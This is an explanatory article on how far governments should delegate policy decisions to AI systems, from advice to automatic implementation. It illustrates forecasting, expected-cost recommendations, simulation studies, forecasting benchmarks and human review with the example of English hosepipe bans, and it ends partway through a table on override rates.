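# AI Policy Recommendations in Government: Advice or Automatic Implementation

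## The steps from forecast to action, and who controls each

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to forecast the effects of policies and recommend which to adopt. They must decide how much force those recommendations carry. The output of an *advisory system* has no effect until a person with authority adopts it. Under *automatic implementation*, a recommendation takes effect without a new human decision in that case.

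Suppose a water authority's AI system forecasts in spring that the reservoirs will run short by late summer, and recommends a hosepipe ban. Such shortages are familiar in England, where water companies decide whether to impose bans. In the summer of 2026, more than half the country was in drought and eight companies had bans in force, according to the Environment Agency's *Why do we have temporary use (hosepipe) bans during a drought?* (2025, since updated). In mid-November, the agency's *Dry Weather Information* (2026) still described the drought as serious.

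### Six steps to a hosepipe ban

The process from the first look at the reservoirs to the last day of the ban has six steps: setting the goal, forecasting, recommending an action, authorising it, carrying it out, and monitoring it with the power to reverse it. Different people can control different steps, and software can take over only some of them.

Setting the goal means deciding how often customers should face water restrictions. According to Dobson, in *How do droughts and hosepipe bans work in the UK*, Thames Water expects to reach its first level of drought measures once in five years on average, its second once in ten, its third once in twenty and its fourth never. The choice of frequencies depends on what people value, not just on rainfall data, because a company could make bans rarer by building reservoirs at its customers' expense or by taking more water out of rivers. AI makes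 this choice harder to leave vague because officials must give a machine-learning algorithm an explicit objective function, the quantity it is to maximise or minimise, as Coglianese and Lehr point out in The Regulatory Review's *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*. The public can also help set the goal, for example through a *citizens' assembly*, a group chosen by lot to represent the public, which studies an issue, deliberates and makes recommendations. The assembly's *mandate* is what the public authority has promised to do with those recommendations.

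The next step is the forecast. For the government's *Drought prospects for spring 2026*, water companies forecast their supplies on the assumption that autumn and winter would bring 100%, 80% or 60% of average rainfall. These scenarios vary the weather, but to choose a policy, the authority also needs *conditional forecasts*, which predict an outcome on the assumption that it adopts a given policy. It might compare August storage with and without a ban from June. If the system attaches probabilities to its forecasts, their *calibration* matters, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated system gives each of many summers a 70% chance of shortage, about 70% of those summers will have one.

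The system makes a recommendation by comparing the conditional forecasts with the goal and proposing one option. Two companies with identical forecasts may rightly get opposite recommendations if one has promised its customers fewer bans. A *decision market*, in which traders bet on the outcomes of alternative policies, can do the same job in place of the model.

At this point, no restriction on watering lawns has taken effect. In many arrangements, the recommendation next goes to *human review*, where an official examines it and can change or reject it. The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject. A low rate is hard to interpret on its own, because the recommendations may be good or the reviewers may have *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it.

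*Authorisation* is the act that gives a recommendation official force. Under section 76 of the *Water Industry Act 1991*, a company may prohibit certain uses of water "if it thinks" that it faces, or may face, a serious shortage. Under section 76B, the ban takes effect only if the company first gives notice in at least two newspapers that circulate in the area and on its own website, with details of how to make representations. Affinity Water's *Statutory Notice* (July 2026), for example, cites the relevant sections and lists the prohibited uses one by one.

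Water companies have a duty to prepare, publish and maintain a drought plan, according to the Environment Agency's *Water company drought plan guideline, 2025* (2025). But including a measure in the plan does not authorise its use, the barrister Michael Bowes stresses in 6 Pump Court's *Environmental Law News Update* (2026). The company still has to meet the legal test and follow the procedure when a drought comes.

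Under the ban, the company must reduce its charges for the prohibited uses, and households must stop using their hosepipes. Anyone who breaks the ban commits an offence and can be fined. Software can do a good deal of the work at this stage without affecting the decision to impose the ban, for instance by calculating the reduction on each bill. Washington, in *Sense making and making sense*, observes that most automated decision-making in government happens at this stage, based on policy that people have already decided. Automation here can still be dangerous, and she gives the example of Robodebt, the Australian scheme that automatically raised debts against welfare recipients.

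The last step is to monitor the effect of the ban and change course if necessary. Reported savings need careful comparison because they can measure different things. Yorkshire Water reported a 10% fall in domestic use when its 2025 ban began, while research after earlier droughts found savings of 3 to 5% in all the water that companies put into their networks. A water company may vary or revoke a ban at any time, but a revocation also requires public notice and cannot take effect until at least one notice has appeared. Ending a ban therefore takes a formal act, as starting one does, so a government that automates the start has to decide separately how to handle the end.

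Policy scholars usually divide the process differently. Medaglia (2025), in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, uses the standard cycle of agenda-setting, formulation, implementation and evaluation, and sorts the uses and risks of AI by stage. This works well for a survey of applications, but it is too coarse to show who decides, because formulation includes both forecasting and recommending, and authorisation has no stage of its own.

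### Degrees between advice and automatic implementation

The same reservoir forecast can lead to a ban in at least five ways. The table shows what the responsible official has to do in each.

| Degree of delegation | For the ban to start | For the ban not to start | To lift a ban in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only: the system forecasts storage and proposes nothing | Think of a ban, compare it with other measures, authorise it | Do nothing | Decide to revoke it |
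| Recommendation: the system proposes a ban | Accept the proposal and authorise it | Do nothing, or reject it | Decide to revoke it, with or without a new recommendation |
| Default: the ban takes effect unless an official objects | Do nothing until the deadline passes | Object before the deadline | Do nothing if lifting is also a default; otherwise revoke it |
| Trigger approved in advance: the ban starts at a set threshold | Nothing new, having approved the rule earlier | Suspend the rule before storage crosses the threshold | Do nothing if the rule has an end point; otherwise revoke it |
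| The system chooses and acts | Do nothing | Notice what is coming and block it | Do nothing if the system also controls lifting; otherwise overrule it |

The biggest difference is between a recommendation and a default, because it determines what happens when the official does nothing. If the official is ill or busy with a burst main, a recommendation sits in the inbox and no ban begins, whereas under a default the ban begins on schedule. The model and the official's power to say no may be identical in both cases, but under a default the people who have to act are those who oppose the ban, not those who want it. A system that informs or recommends is advisory. Defaults, triggers and systems that act alone are all forms of automatic implementation, because none of them needs a new human decision for the ban to start.

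A *trigger* is a rule fixed in advance that starts an action when a forecast or measurement crosses a threshold. People still exercise judgement under a trigger, but they do so early and for a whole class of cases. For example, a water board might approve in January a hosepipe ban for any summer in which storage falls below a certain level. The board chooses both the measure and the level before it knows what conditions that summer will bring. If the system instead chooses the measure and carries it out, it might impose a hosepipe ban one year and lower mains pressure the next.

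English water companies use the word "trigger" more loosely. The government's guide *How water companies plan for dry weather and drought* explains that companies monitor indicators such as rainfall and river flows, and take the actions in their plans when these reach certain points. At Colliford reservoir, according to Bristol Water's *Drought Plan* (2026), the triggers are storage control curves that "help us consider" when to implement drought actions. Someone still has to decide whether to act when storage crosses a curve, so in the table's terms these triggers are closer to recommendations.

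Engineers have used graded scales of this kind for almost half a century. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied underwater vehicles controlled remotely by a person with help from a computer. They proposed ten levels of automation, from full human control to a computer that decides and acts alone. At one level in between, the computer goes ahead unless the human stops it in time. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that they proposed the scale because people at the time tended to think a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to choose, but Sheridan and Verplank had never intended it to.

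A single scale also gives one rating to a system whose steps may be automated to different extents, and this weakness matters more for policy. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers can automate four kinds of function, each to a different extent: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A water company might leave its gauges and forecasts entirely to machines while only its directors can authorise action, so the level of automation has to be assessed separately for each step.

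*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces current scales for AI agents, meaning systems that can take actions with software tools, back through the levels of driving automation to the 1978 scale. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose one of these scales in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task.

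The same holds for a hosepipe ban. An agent could gather the data, run the forecasts and draft the statutory notice without consulting anyone, and it would still be advisory if only a director could publish the notice. A crude float gauge wired to a pre-approved rule would be automatic implementation, even though it has no intelligence. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out an intended action, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. So withholding access to the company's website is one practical way to keep a system advisory.

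Governments already delegate decisions. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) discusses using AI to govern AI and draws on administrative law, which has long dealt with agencies that know more than the legislatures that create them and may drift from their original goals. Drought law also delegates powers, and it requires more authorisation for harsher measures. Water companies can impose hosepipe bans themselves, but restrictions on commercial uses such as mechanical vehicle washers need an ordinary drought order from the Secretary of State. Emergency drought orders, which can put whole areas on standpipes, must meet a further legal condition. A government could grade an AI system's powers in the same way, for example by letting it trigger publicity campaigns but only recommend standpipes.

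### One person's case and everybody's rule

A hosepipe ban is a general policy, like a budget or a speed limit, because it applies to everyone in the area. A court's decision to fine one gardener for breaking the ban is an individual decision, as is a ruling on a benefit claim. Coglianese and Lehr call automated general policymaking "regulating by robot" and automated individual decision-making "adjudicating by algorithm".

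American constitutional law treats individual decisions and general rules differently. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), a property owner complained that it had no chance to be heard before state boards raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. The US Supreme Court ruled against the company. Justice Holmes distinguished an earlier Denver case about a paving tax, in which a small number of owners, each affected on individual grounds, did have a right to a hearing. He reasoned that when a rule covers more than a few people, giving each of them a direct voice is impracticable, and that they are protected by "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". So a person can contest the facts behind a bad individual decision but must rely mainly on politics to change a bad general rule. If a machine makes the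 rule, that protection depends on how much power the public has over whoever controls the machine.

Much of the evidence about officials and algorithms comes from decisions about individuals. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes how judges, police officers, teachers and social workers apply policy to particular people, under pressure both to be consistent and to respond to each person's circumstances. Agencies adopt algorithms largely to make decisions more consistent, and the article cites evidence that algorithms make policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants do.

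Automation bias probably carries over to drought decisions to some extent, since it is a human habit and there is no obvious reason for it to disappear when the subject changes. The rates measured in benefits offices may not carry over. A benefits office handles thousands of similar claims, so researchers can count the errors and compare reviewers. If a company expects to need a drought measure once in twenty years, an official would see about two cases in a forty-year career, too few to learn from and far too few to estimate an override rate.

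The forecasts also serve different purposes. An office deciding whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit may need only an accurate classification, while a water company needs to know what a ban would change. Coglianese and Lehr concede that machine learning does not by itself support causal claims, so an agency cannot use it to show that a regulation reduces some harm. They argue that US law would accept the regulation anyway if it optimises a well-constructed objective function. They may be right, but a lawful ban that saves no water is still a poor policy. To predict whether a ban would save water, the company needs evidence from past bans or an explicit model of how customers respond.

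Discretion also means something different for policy recommendations than for decisions about individual cases. A social worker who departs from an algorithm's score may know something about the family that isn't in the data. A director who rejects a recommended ban may agree with every number in the forecast but care more about allotments than river levels. Counting the rejection as a reviewer's error or success would miss that the disagreement is about the goal.

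Finally, a study's findings may apply only to the kind of AI it examined. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) reviewed recent, highly cited papers in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* and found that 41% drew more general conclusions than the system they studied could support. They note that a system that only "suggests" may produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of text. How caseworkers react to a score between one and ten is weak evidence of how a company's board will react to a fluent ten-page case for a ban.

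## How an AI system produces a policy recommendation

To recommend a hosepipe ban, for example, an AI system lists the options, forecasts the outcome of each, assigns values to those outcomes, and ranks the options by the result. Software can carry out all four steps, but assigning values requires a figure that forecasts don't provide.

### The expected-cost calculation

Suppose a water authority has three options for the summer: do nothing, ban hosepipes, or ration water by cutting off the supply for part of each day. Its model puts the chance of a serious shortage at 12% with no action, 4% with a ban and 1% with rationing. The ban would cost £2 million, counting enforcement, lost trade and inconvenience to households, and rationing would cost £15 million. The authority reckons that a shortage would cost £100 million. It can combine these invented figures by working out the expected cost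 of each option:

expected cost = cost of the measure + (chance of a shortage under that measure × cost of a shortage)

| Option | Cost of the measure | Chance of a shortage | Chance × £100 million | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | £0 | 12% | £12 million | £12 million |
| Hosepipe ban | £2 million | 4% | £4 million | £6 million |
| Rationing | £15 million | 1% | £1 million | £16 million |

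The system recommends the ban because it has the lowest expected cost, £6 million. That figure is the average of two possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. A ban this summer has a 96% chance of costing £2 million and a 4% chance of costing £102 million.

The result depends on the £100 million figure for the cost of a shortage. The ban costs £2 million more than doing nothing and lowers the risk by 8 percentage points, so it is worth choosing only if a shortage costs more than £25 million (£2 million divided by 0.08). Rationing costs £13 million more than the ban and lowers the risk by another 3 points, so it is worth choosing over the ban only if a shortage costs more than about £433 million. An official who puts the cost of a shortage at £20 million should therefore do nothing, and one who puts it at £500 million should ration, even if both accept every forecast in the table.

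Part of the cost of a shortage is lost trade, which an economist can estimate. The rest is dead fish, dirty hospitals and elderly people carrying buckets from a standpipe, and the value put on avoiding these depends on how much people care about them. Who should set that value is a political question, and a citizens' assembly is one possible answer. The value doesn't have to be precise in this case, since a director who puts the cost of a shortage at £50 million and one who puts it at £400 million would both vote for the ban.

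The formula also contains value judgements that are easier to miss. It adds up costs regardless of who bears them, so £2 million spread over a million gardens counts the same as £2 million falling on forty car washes. It also treats a 1% chance of losing £100 million as no worse than a certain loss of £1 million. An authority that disagrees with either judgement has to change the formula.

### Where the options come from

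The system can rank only the options on the list. If nobody has thought of repairing leaks or buying water from a neighbouring company, it cannot recommend either, however good the forecasts are.

Officials now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help write such lists. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* describes a 2024 demonstration of Redbox, a tool built for the British civil service. Redbox analysed a document on problems with the National Grid and summarised ideas for improving the grid from a report by the energy regulator. Singapore's government has a tool, Ideathon, that lets officials adjust how creative its answers are.

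The institute warns that these models tend to give standard answers unless the user pushes them. They also lack knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how hospital staff game the current rules. Both weaknesses tilt the list towards measures that many people have already written about. The institute also worries that a model may put some political principles above others without the official noticing, so that the minister gets advice based on assumptions the minister rejects. This can happen before anyone has assigned a value to any outcome. For example, a list that contains only restrictions on households already rules out making the water company fix its leaks.

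### Simulated interventions

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, built a system that covers every step from policy options to ranking. They studied the harm that generative AI might do through the media, in particular political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public read short stories about these harms and proposed remedies, such as news publishers being open about their use of AI. They proposed 31 remedies for political manipulation alone, which can be combined in more than 2 billion ways.

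To forecast the effect of a combination, a language model rewrote three of the stories as if those measures were in force. A model then rated the old and new versions for the severity of the harm and the number of people affected, and the system took the fall in the ratings as the benefit. The full score for a combination was

F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the perceived reduction in harm, C the cost of the measures as judged by experts, and D how much the public wanted them. The weights α, β and γ say how much each of these matters, and the user has to choose them before the search begins.

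Because there were too many combinations to score them all, the researchers searched with a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on evolution. It scores a random set of combinations, then pairs up combinations from the set, favouring those with higher scores. It swaps parts within each pair, occasionally makes a random change, and repeats the process until the scores stop improving. The method finds good combinations but not necessarily the best one, and repeated runs with the same weights often gave different answers.

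Changing the weights changed the recommendation a great deal. When only harm counted, the system recommended 11 measures on average, and perceived severity fell by 1.76 points on a five-point scale. When harm and cost counted equally and public preference did not count, it recommended only three measures, and severity fell by 1.67 points. When all three factors counted equally, it usually recommended a single measure, and severity fell by 1.28 points. It recommended so few in that case partly because the formula adds up the costs of all the chosen measures but averages their popularity. Each extra measure therefore raises the cost, but only an unusually popular one raises D.

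The researchers, who served as the experts, also marked some proposals as legally or technically impossible. In runs that ignored cost, the system could still pick these proposals, and it picked at least one in 67% of those runs. One of the impossible proposals was a law against using AI to misrepresent the facts, which the public might well like but a court would probably strike down.

The forecasting step is the weakest part because a language model writes the story, and a model told to describe a world with a remedy in force will tend to describe a better world. Barnett and colleagues checked their rating model, OpenAI's o3-mini, against 109 people in the United States. Its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for the number of people affected, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the model rates stories much as people do. The researchers acknowledge that they measured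 perceived harm, not actual harm. They intend the method as a cheap way to choose which policies deserve a proper evaluation, at $60 to $180 a run, and they oppose using it to replace decision-makers.

Other researchers simulate the people whom a policy affects. In older agent-based models, a programmer had to write rules for how each simulated person behaves. A language model can generate that behaviour from a description of the person. But most of this work has not been checked against observed behaviour, according to *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026). Researchers usually ask whether the results look plausible or match controlled experiments. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes emergency planners who wanted something better than their existing tabletop exercises. It concluded that such simulations can help under the right conditions, but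 it found the outputs hard to validate and warned that users may overlook errors as their trust grows.

### Simulated stakeholders

A language model can also play a policy's stakeholders and criticise a draft on their behalf. *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, describes a small experiment of this kind. RAND's researchers gave a model the policy's objectives, its resource limits and descriptions of several virtual stakeholders. The stakeholders assessed the draft against their main concerns and suggested changes. The model kept the changes that improved overall satisfaction, wrote a new draft and put it to the stakeholders again.

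RAND used the procedure to write a strategy for reducing violent crime. The result was much more detailed and closer to the evidence than the strategy the model wrote when simply asked for one. RAND considers such drafts suitable only for starting a discussion among people. That seems right, since the same model wrote the draft, generated the objections and chose which to accept, whereas a real police union could keep objecting.

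To test how well simulated stakeholders match real ones, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, compared models' predictions about 153 AI policies with what experts had written about who gained and who lost. They either asked a model about all the stakeholders in a single prompt or used a separate AI agent for each stakeholder. The single prompt did better with all three models tested, by 0.07 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and letting the agents read each other's answers and revise their own barely helped. RAND described its stakeholders inside its prompts, which is closer to the single-prompt method. The models tested were GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all far behind today's best, so the gap may have closed since.

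In simulated negotiations, agents often agreed to a partner's proposal, which looks like coalition-building. Le and colleagues replayed 121 of these agreements with and without the proposal. The agents chose the proposed action in 5.8% of cases with no proposal, 35.5% with the partner's full pitch, and 40.5% when the researchers merely listed the action as an available option. The partner's arguments therefore added nothing to the effect of listing the action. When an official sees simulated farmers and water companies agree on a plan, the agreement may only reflect the plan having been presented as an option.

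Le and colleagues also tested whether models could predict which of 99 bills would pass, which is useful to know before recommending one. A rule based only on whether the bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86, where guessing would score 0.5. A model given the bill's text scored 0.80. It beat the rule, with a score of 0.89, only when it was also given a record of earlier events.

### Comparisons with experts

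*Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) also compared complete recommendations from models with those of human experts, using DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o on social security in China. The models were good at connecting health care, finance and civil affairs, which human specialists tend to treat separately. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model, gave more comprehensive and feasible recommendations than GPT-4o and took more account of local conditions. But the study's method could not measure how much better or worse the models were than the human researchers. According to the paper, the models may also produce recommendations that are sound in theory but ignore how institutions really work.

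*Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) asked models to write recommendations from the evidence in reports and compared the results with a reference set. The models consistently did better with a prompt designed by subject experts than with the alternative.

Models have done worse when asked for a ranking without an explicit calculation. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), language models ranked homeless people by their priority for help. The rankings varied with the model and the wording of the prompt, and their correlation with official scoring systems was near zero or negative. The study tested decisions about individuals rather than policies, and newer models may be more consistent. Even if they are, a ranking without a calculation gives an official no formula to check line by line and no figure, such as the £100 million, to dispute.

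All these comparisons measure only whether a model agrees with experts or with the public, and experts can be wrong about what a policy will do. Comparing forecasts with what later happened is a better test.

### How accurate AI forecasts are

By that test, AI has improved very quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems answer the same questions as a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question.

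The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question it is

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the bots gave a drought a 60% chance and the professionals gave it 50%. If the drought comes, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5), or about +18. If it doesn't, the comparison is between 40% and 50%, and they score about −22. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

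A simpler scoring rule than the logarithmic one would reward dishonesty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting whether a die will land on six. If the score were just the probability given to the actual result, a forecaster who believed in the true chance of 17% would do better on average by saying 5%. Under the logarithmic rule, forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. The water authority needs honest probabilities because the expected-cost formula multiplies the stated probability by £100 million, so an exaggerated probability exaggerates the expected cost.

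The bots' average score over six seasons shows how fast the gap has closed:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score about −20 if they gave a 41% probability to events that happened when the professionals gave 50%. A score of −0.26 is equivalent to giving 49.9%. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 about 94% of the time, so the summer result does not show that the professionals are better. It also does not prove that the teams are equally good. In spring, when the teams shared 99 questions, Metaculus calculated that the bots' true average score could plausibly be between −4.87 and +2.37.

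An agency that buys a single forecasting system is unlikely to get the team's accuracy. The summer team combined the ten bots with the best records on other questions. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Adding more bots to the team did not help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

A second benchmark gave similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. However, the institute had last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and extrapolated from them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) also notes that many of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and that entrants see the market price. By August, 442 forecasters had done worse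 than the price they were shown. None had clearly beaten it, and neither had the superforecasters. A system that stays close to a good market price will look accurate, but it has no such price to copy when advising a water company on rationing.

### From events to the effects of policies

Tournament questions are about events. In spring 2026, for example, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver and what American petrol would cost in April, and both questions were answered within months. The water authority, by contrast, has to forecast the same summer under three options and will see the result of only one. If it imposes the ban, the 4% forecast can be compared with what happens, but the 12% and 1% forecasts can never be checked.

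The authority also needs the model to estimate accurately how much each option changes the risk. With a shortage valued at £100 million, the ban is better than doing nothing as long as it cuts the risk by more than 2 percentage points. Suppose the model overestimates the chance of dry weather and puts all three chances of a shortage 5 points too high, at 17%, 9% and 6%. The expected costs become £17 million, £11 million and £21 million, and the ban is still the cheapest option by the same margins. If another model gets the 12% right but predicts that a ban would only reduce it to 11%, the ban's expected cost rises to £13 million, and the system wrongly recommends doing nothing. The second model would do better than the first in a tournament about droughts in years without bans, but it gives worse advice.

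Some forecasting skill should carry over to policy recommendations. Good forecasters look up how often similar things have happened and give due weight to the status quo, and both habits help in judging a policy. Barnett and colleagues cite more direct evidence from research in which language models sometimes predicted the effects of experimental treatments better than human forecasters did, although those treatments had all been tested in experiments.

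Precedents probably matter a lot. When Le and colleagues gave models 16 earlier policies labelled with who had gained and lost, the models' predictions improved in eight of nine settings. A new policy has no such record, whereas English water companies have imposed many hosepipe bans that a model can learn from. Even that record can mislead, because companies impose bans in summers when shortages are already likely.

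Governments could test how well an AI system predicts the effects of policies by asking it for forecasts before pilot schemes and randomised trials, then scoring them against the measured effects. These tests would cover only policies mild enough to try out, not the harshest measures. Thames Water, for example, plans never to reach its fourth level of drought measures, so there may never be results to compare with a forecast of their effects.

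## What officials do with AI advice

When an AI system only advises, the official who reviews its recommendations has to reject the bad ones and accept the good ones, and people can fail at either. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias with *algorithm aversion*, which leads people to follow too little advice, even after seeing evidence that the machine is more accurate than they are.

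Automation bias can lead officials to take a wrong action or miss a necessary one. A water board might impose a hosepipe ban because the software recommends one, even though the reservoir keeper has phoned to say that the gauge is broken. The board might also ignore a visibly shrinking river because the software has raised no alarm.

### Following advice selectively

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants assessed schoolteachers with the help of a prediction of each teacher's performance, which other evidence contradicted. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert in both the first experiment, with 605 people, and the second, with 904.

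The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype, called *selective adherence*, was about as strong with the human expert's advice as with the algorithm's.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to bias. They may be right, but civil servants might also differ from the general public in ordinary times. The experiments are of limited use for judging human review because they show only that people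 trusted the machine no more than an expert, and people may trust both too much.

Judges have shown something like selective adherence in real cases. Kentucky introduced a risk-assessment tool to help them decide whom to release before trial. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges ignored the tool's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities grew, and the total number of releases did not rise.

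Policy advice may also change what the reviewer wants. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which people who used a biased model shifted their decisions about public spending towards its bias. This happened regardless of their political affiliation, and most did not notice it. A reviewer who has adopted a system's priorities in this way will find little to object to in its recommendations.

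### Caseworkers with a chatbot

In *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues tested how well people spot a chatbot's mistakes. The 125 participants were caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food-stamp rules. A control group worked unaided, while the others saw a suggested answer to every question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance, including a set number of wrong ones, so they knew each simulated chatbot's exact accuracy.

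| Accuracy of the chatbot | Average accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The advice helped, but caseworkers with the best chatbots scored at least 20 points lower than they would have by accepting every suggestion. On hard questions, they got only 65% right even when the chatbot made no mistakes.

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions. Unaided caseworkers got 75% of these right, while those who saw a wrong suggestion got about 30%, so many gave up a correct answer they could have reached alone. Caseworkers had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was, since the correlation between their estimates and its actual accuracy was 0.04. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots.

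About 37% of the participants failed a check on whether they were reading carefully. The researchers kept them in the main results because real caseworkers are distracted too. But real caseworkers can also stop asking an AI for advice, and use of a caseworker chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week trial in Los Angeles, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

### People and AI together

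The caseworkers with good chatbots did better than people alone and worse than the AI alone. That was already the usual result before generative AI came into wide use. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

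The shortfall depended on who was better at the task. The combination beat both, by 0.46, when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy, the AI managed 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI again scored 73%, and together they scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

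The 2024 figures are dated because most of the systems behind them were not generative. In October 2026, the same team published an analysis covering only generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It drew on 420 papers and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the combination scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. Still, the new result matches the old one, and the two analyses share almost no studies.

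If the law requires an official to decide, AI advice helps on average. If the system could act alone, adding a human reviewer may make decisions less accurate. However, accuracy is only part of a reviewer's job. A reviewer may also notice that the task itself is the wrong one, which these experiments don't measure because they only test performance at a set task.

### A child-protection trial

In one large field trial, officials with access to an algorithm probably did better than the officials or the algorithm would have done alone. The officials were social workers in an American county who meet each weekday morning, in teams of about five, to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, gave the teams access to a risk score in a random selection of 4,681 cases. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted how likely a child was to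 be taken into foster care within two years. Teams could ignore the score, but they looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among the children whose cases came with a score, although the teams did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score saved them work on the family's history, so they could concentrate on recent changes.

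The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills had to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, and they estimated that the teams did better. The 21% reduction is firmer evidence, because it comes from a randomised comparison and from hospital records that the social workers did not control.

### Reading an override rate

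Most agencies have no such trial, but they can count how often staff reject the system's recommendations. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, the software scored each piece of information from 0 to 8. One question asked for the main obstacle to returning to work and offered 22 set answers, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin.

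The Polish system began as an advisory tool, and clerks could change the profile. Early figures suggested that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most clerks lacked time to consider each decision in detail and feared repercussions from their supervisors.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has a much higher override rate. Since 2016 its child-welfare staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of abuse and neglect much as the tool in the trial does. The software preselects an investigation for the riskiest cases, and staff overrode that choice 39% of the time between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The software now also preselects no investigation for some low-risk cases, and supervisors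 still "regularly" override its choices, according to the department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

It is tempting to conclude that the staff in Allegheny were alert and the Polish clerks were not. AlgorithmWatch's account of the clerks supports that, but the rates alone do not, because an override rate mixes three unknown quantities:

override rate = (share of recommendations that are wrong × share of those that staff reject) + (share that are right × share of those that staff reject)

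Two invented offices, each with 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and an override rate of 1%, show how much this can hide:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 9 | 5 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 2 | 200 |

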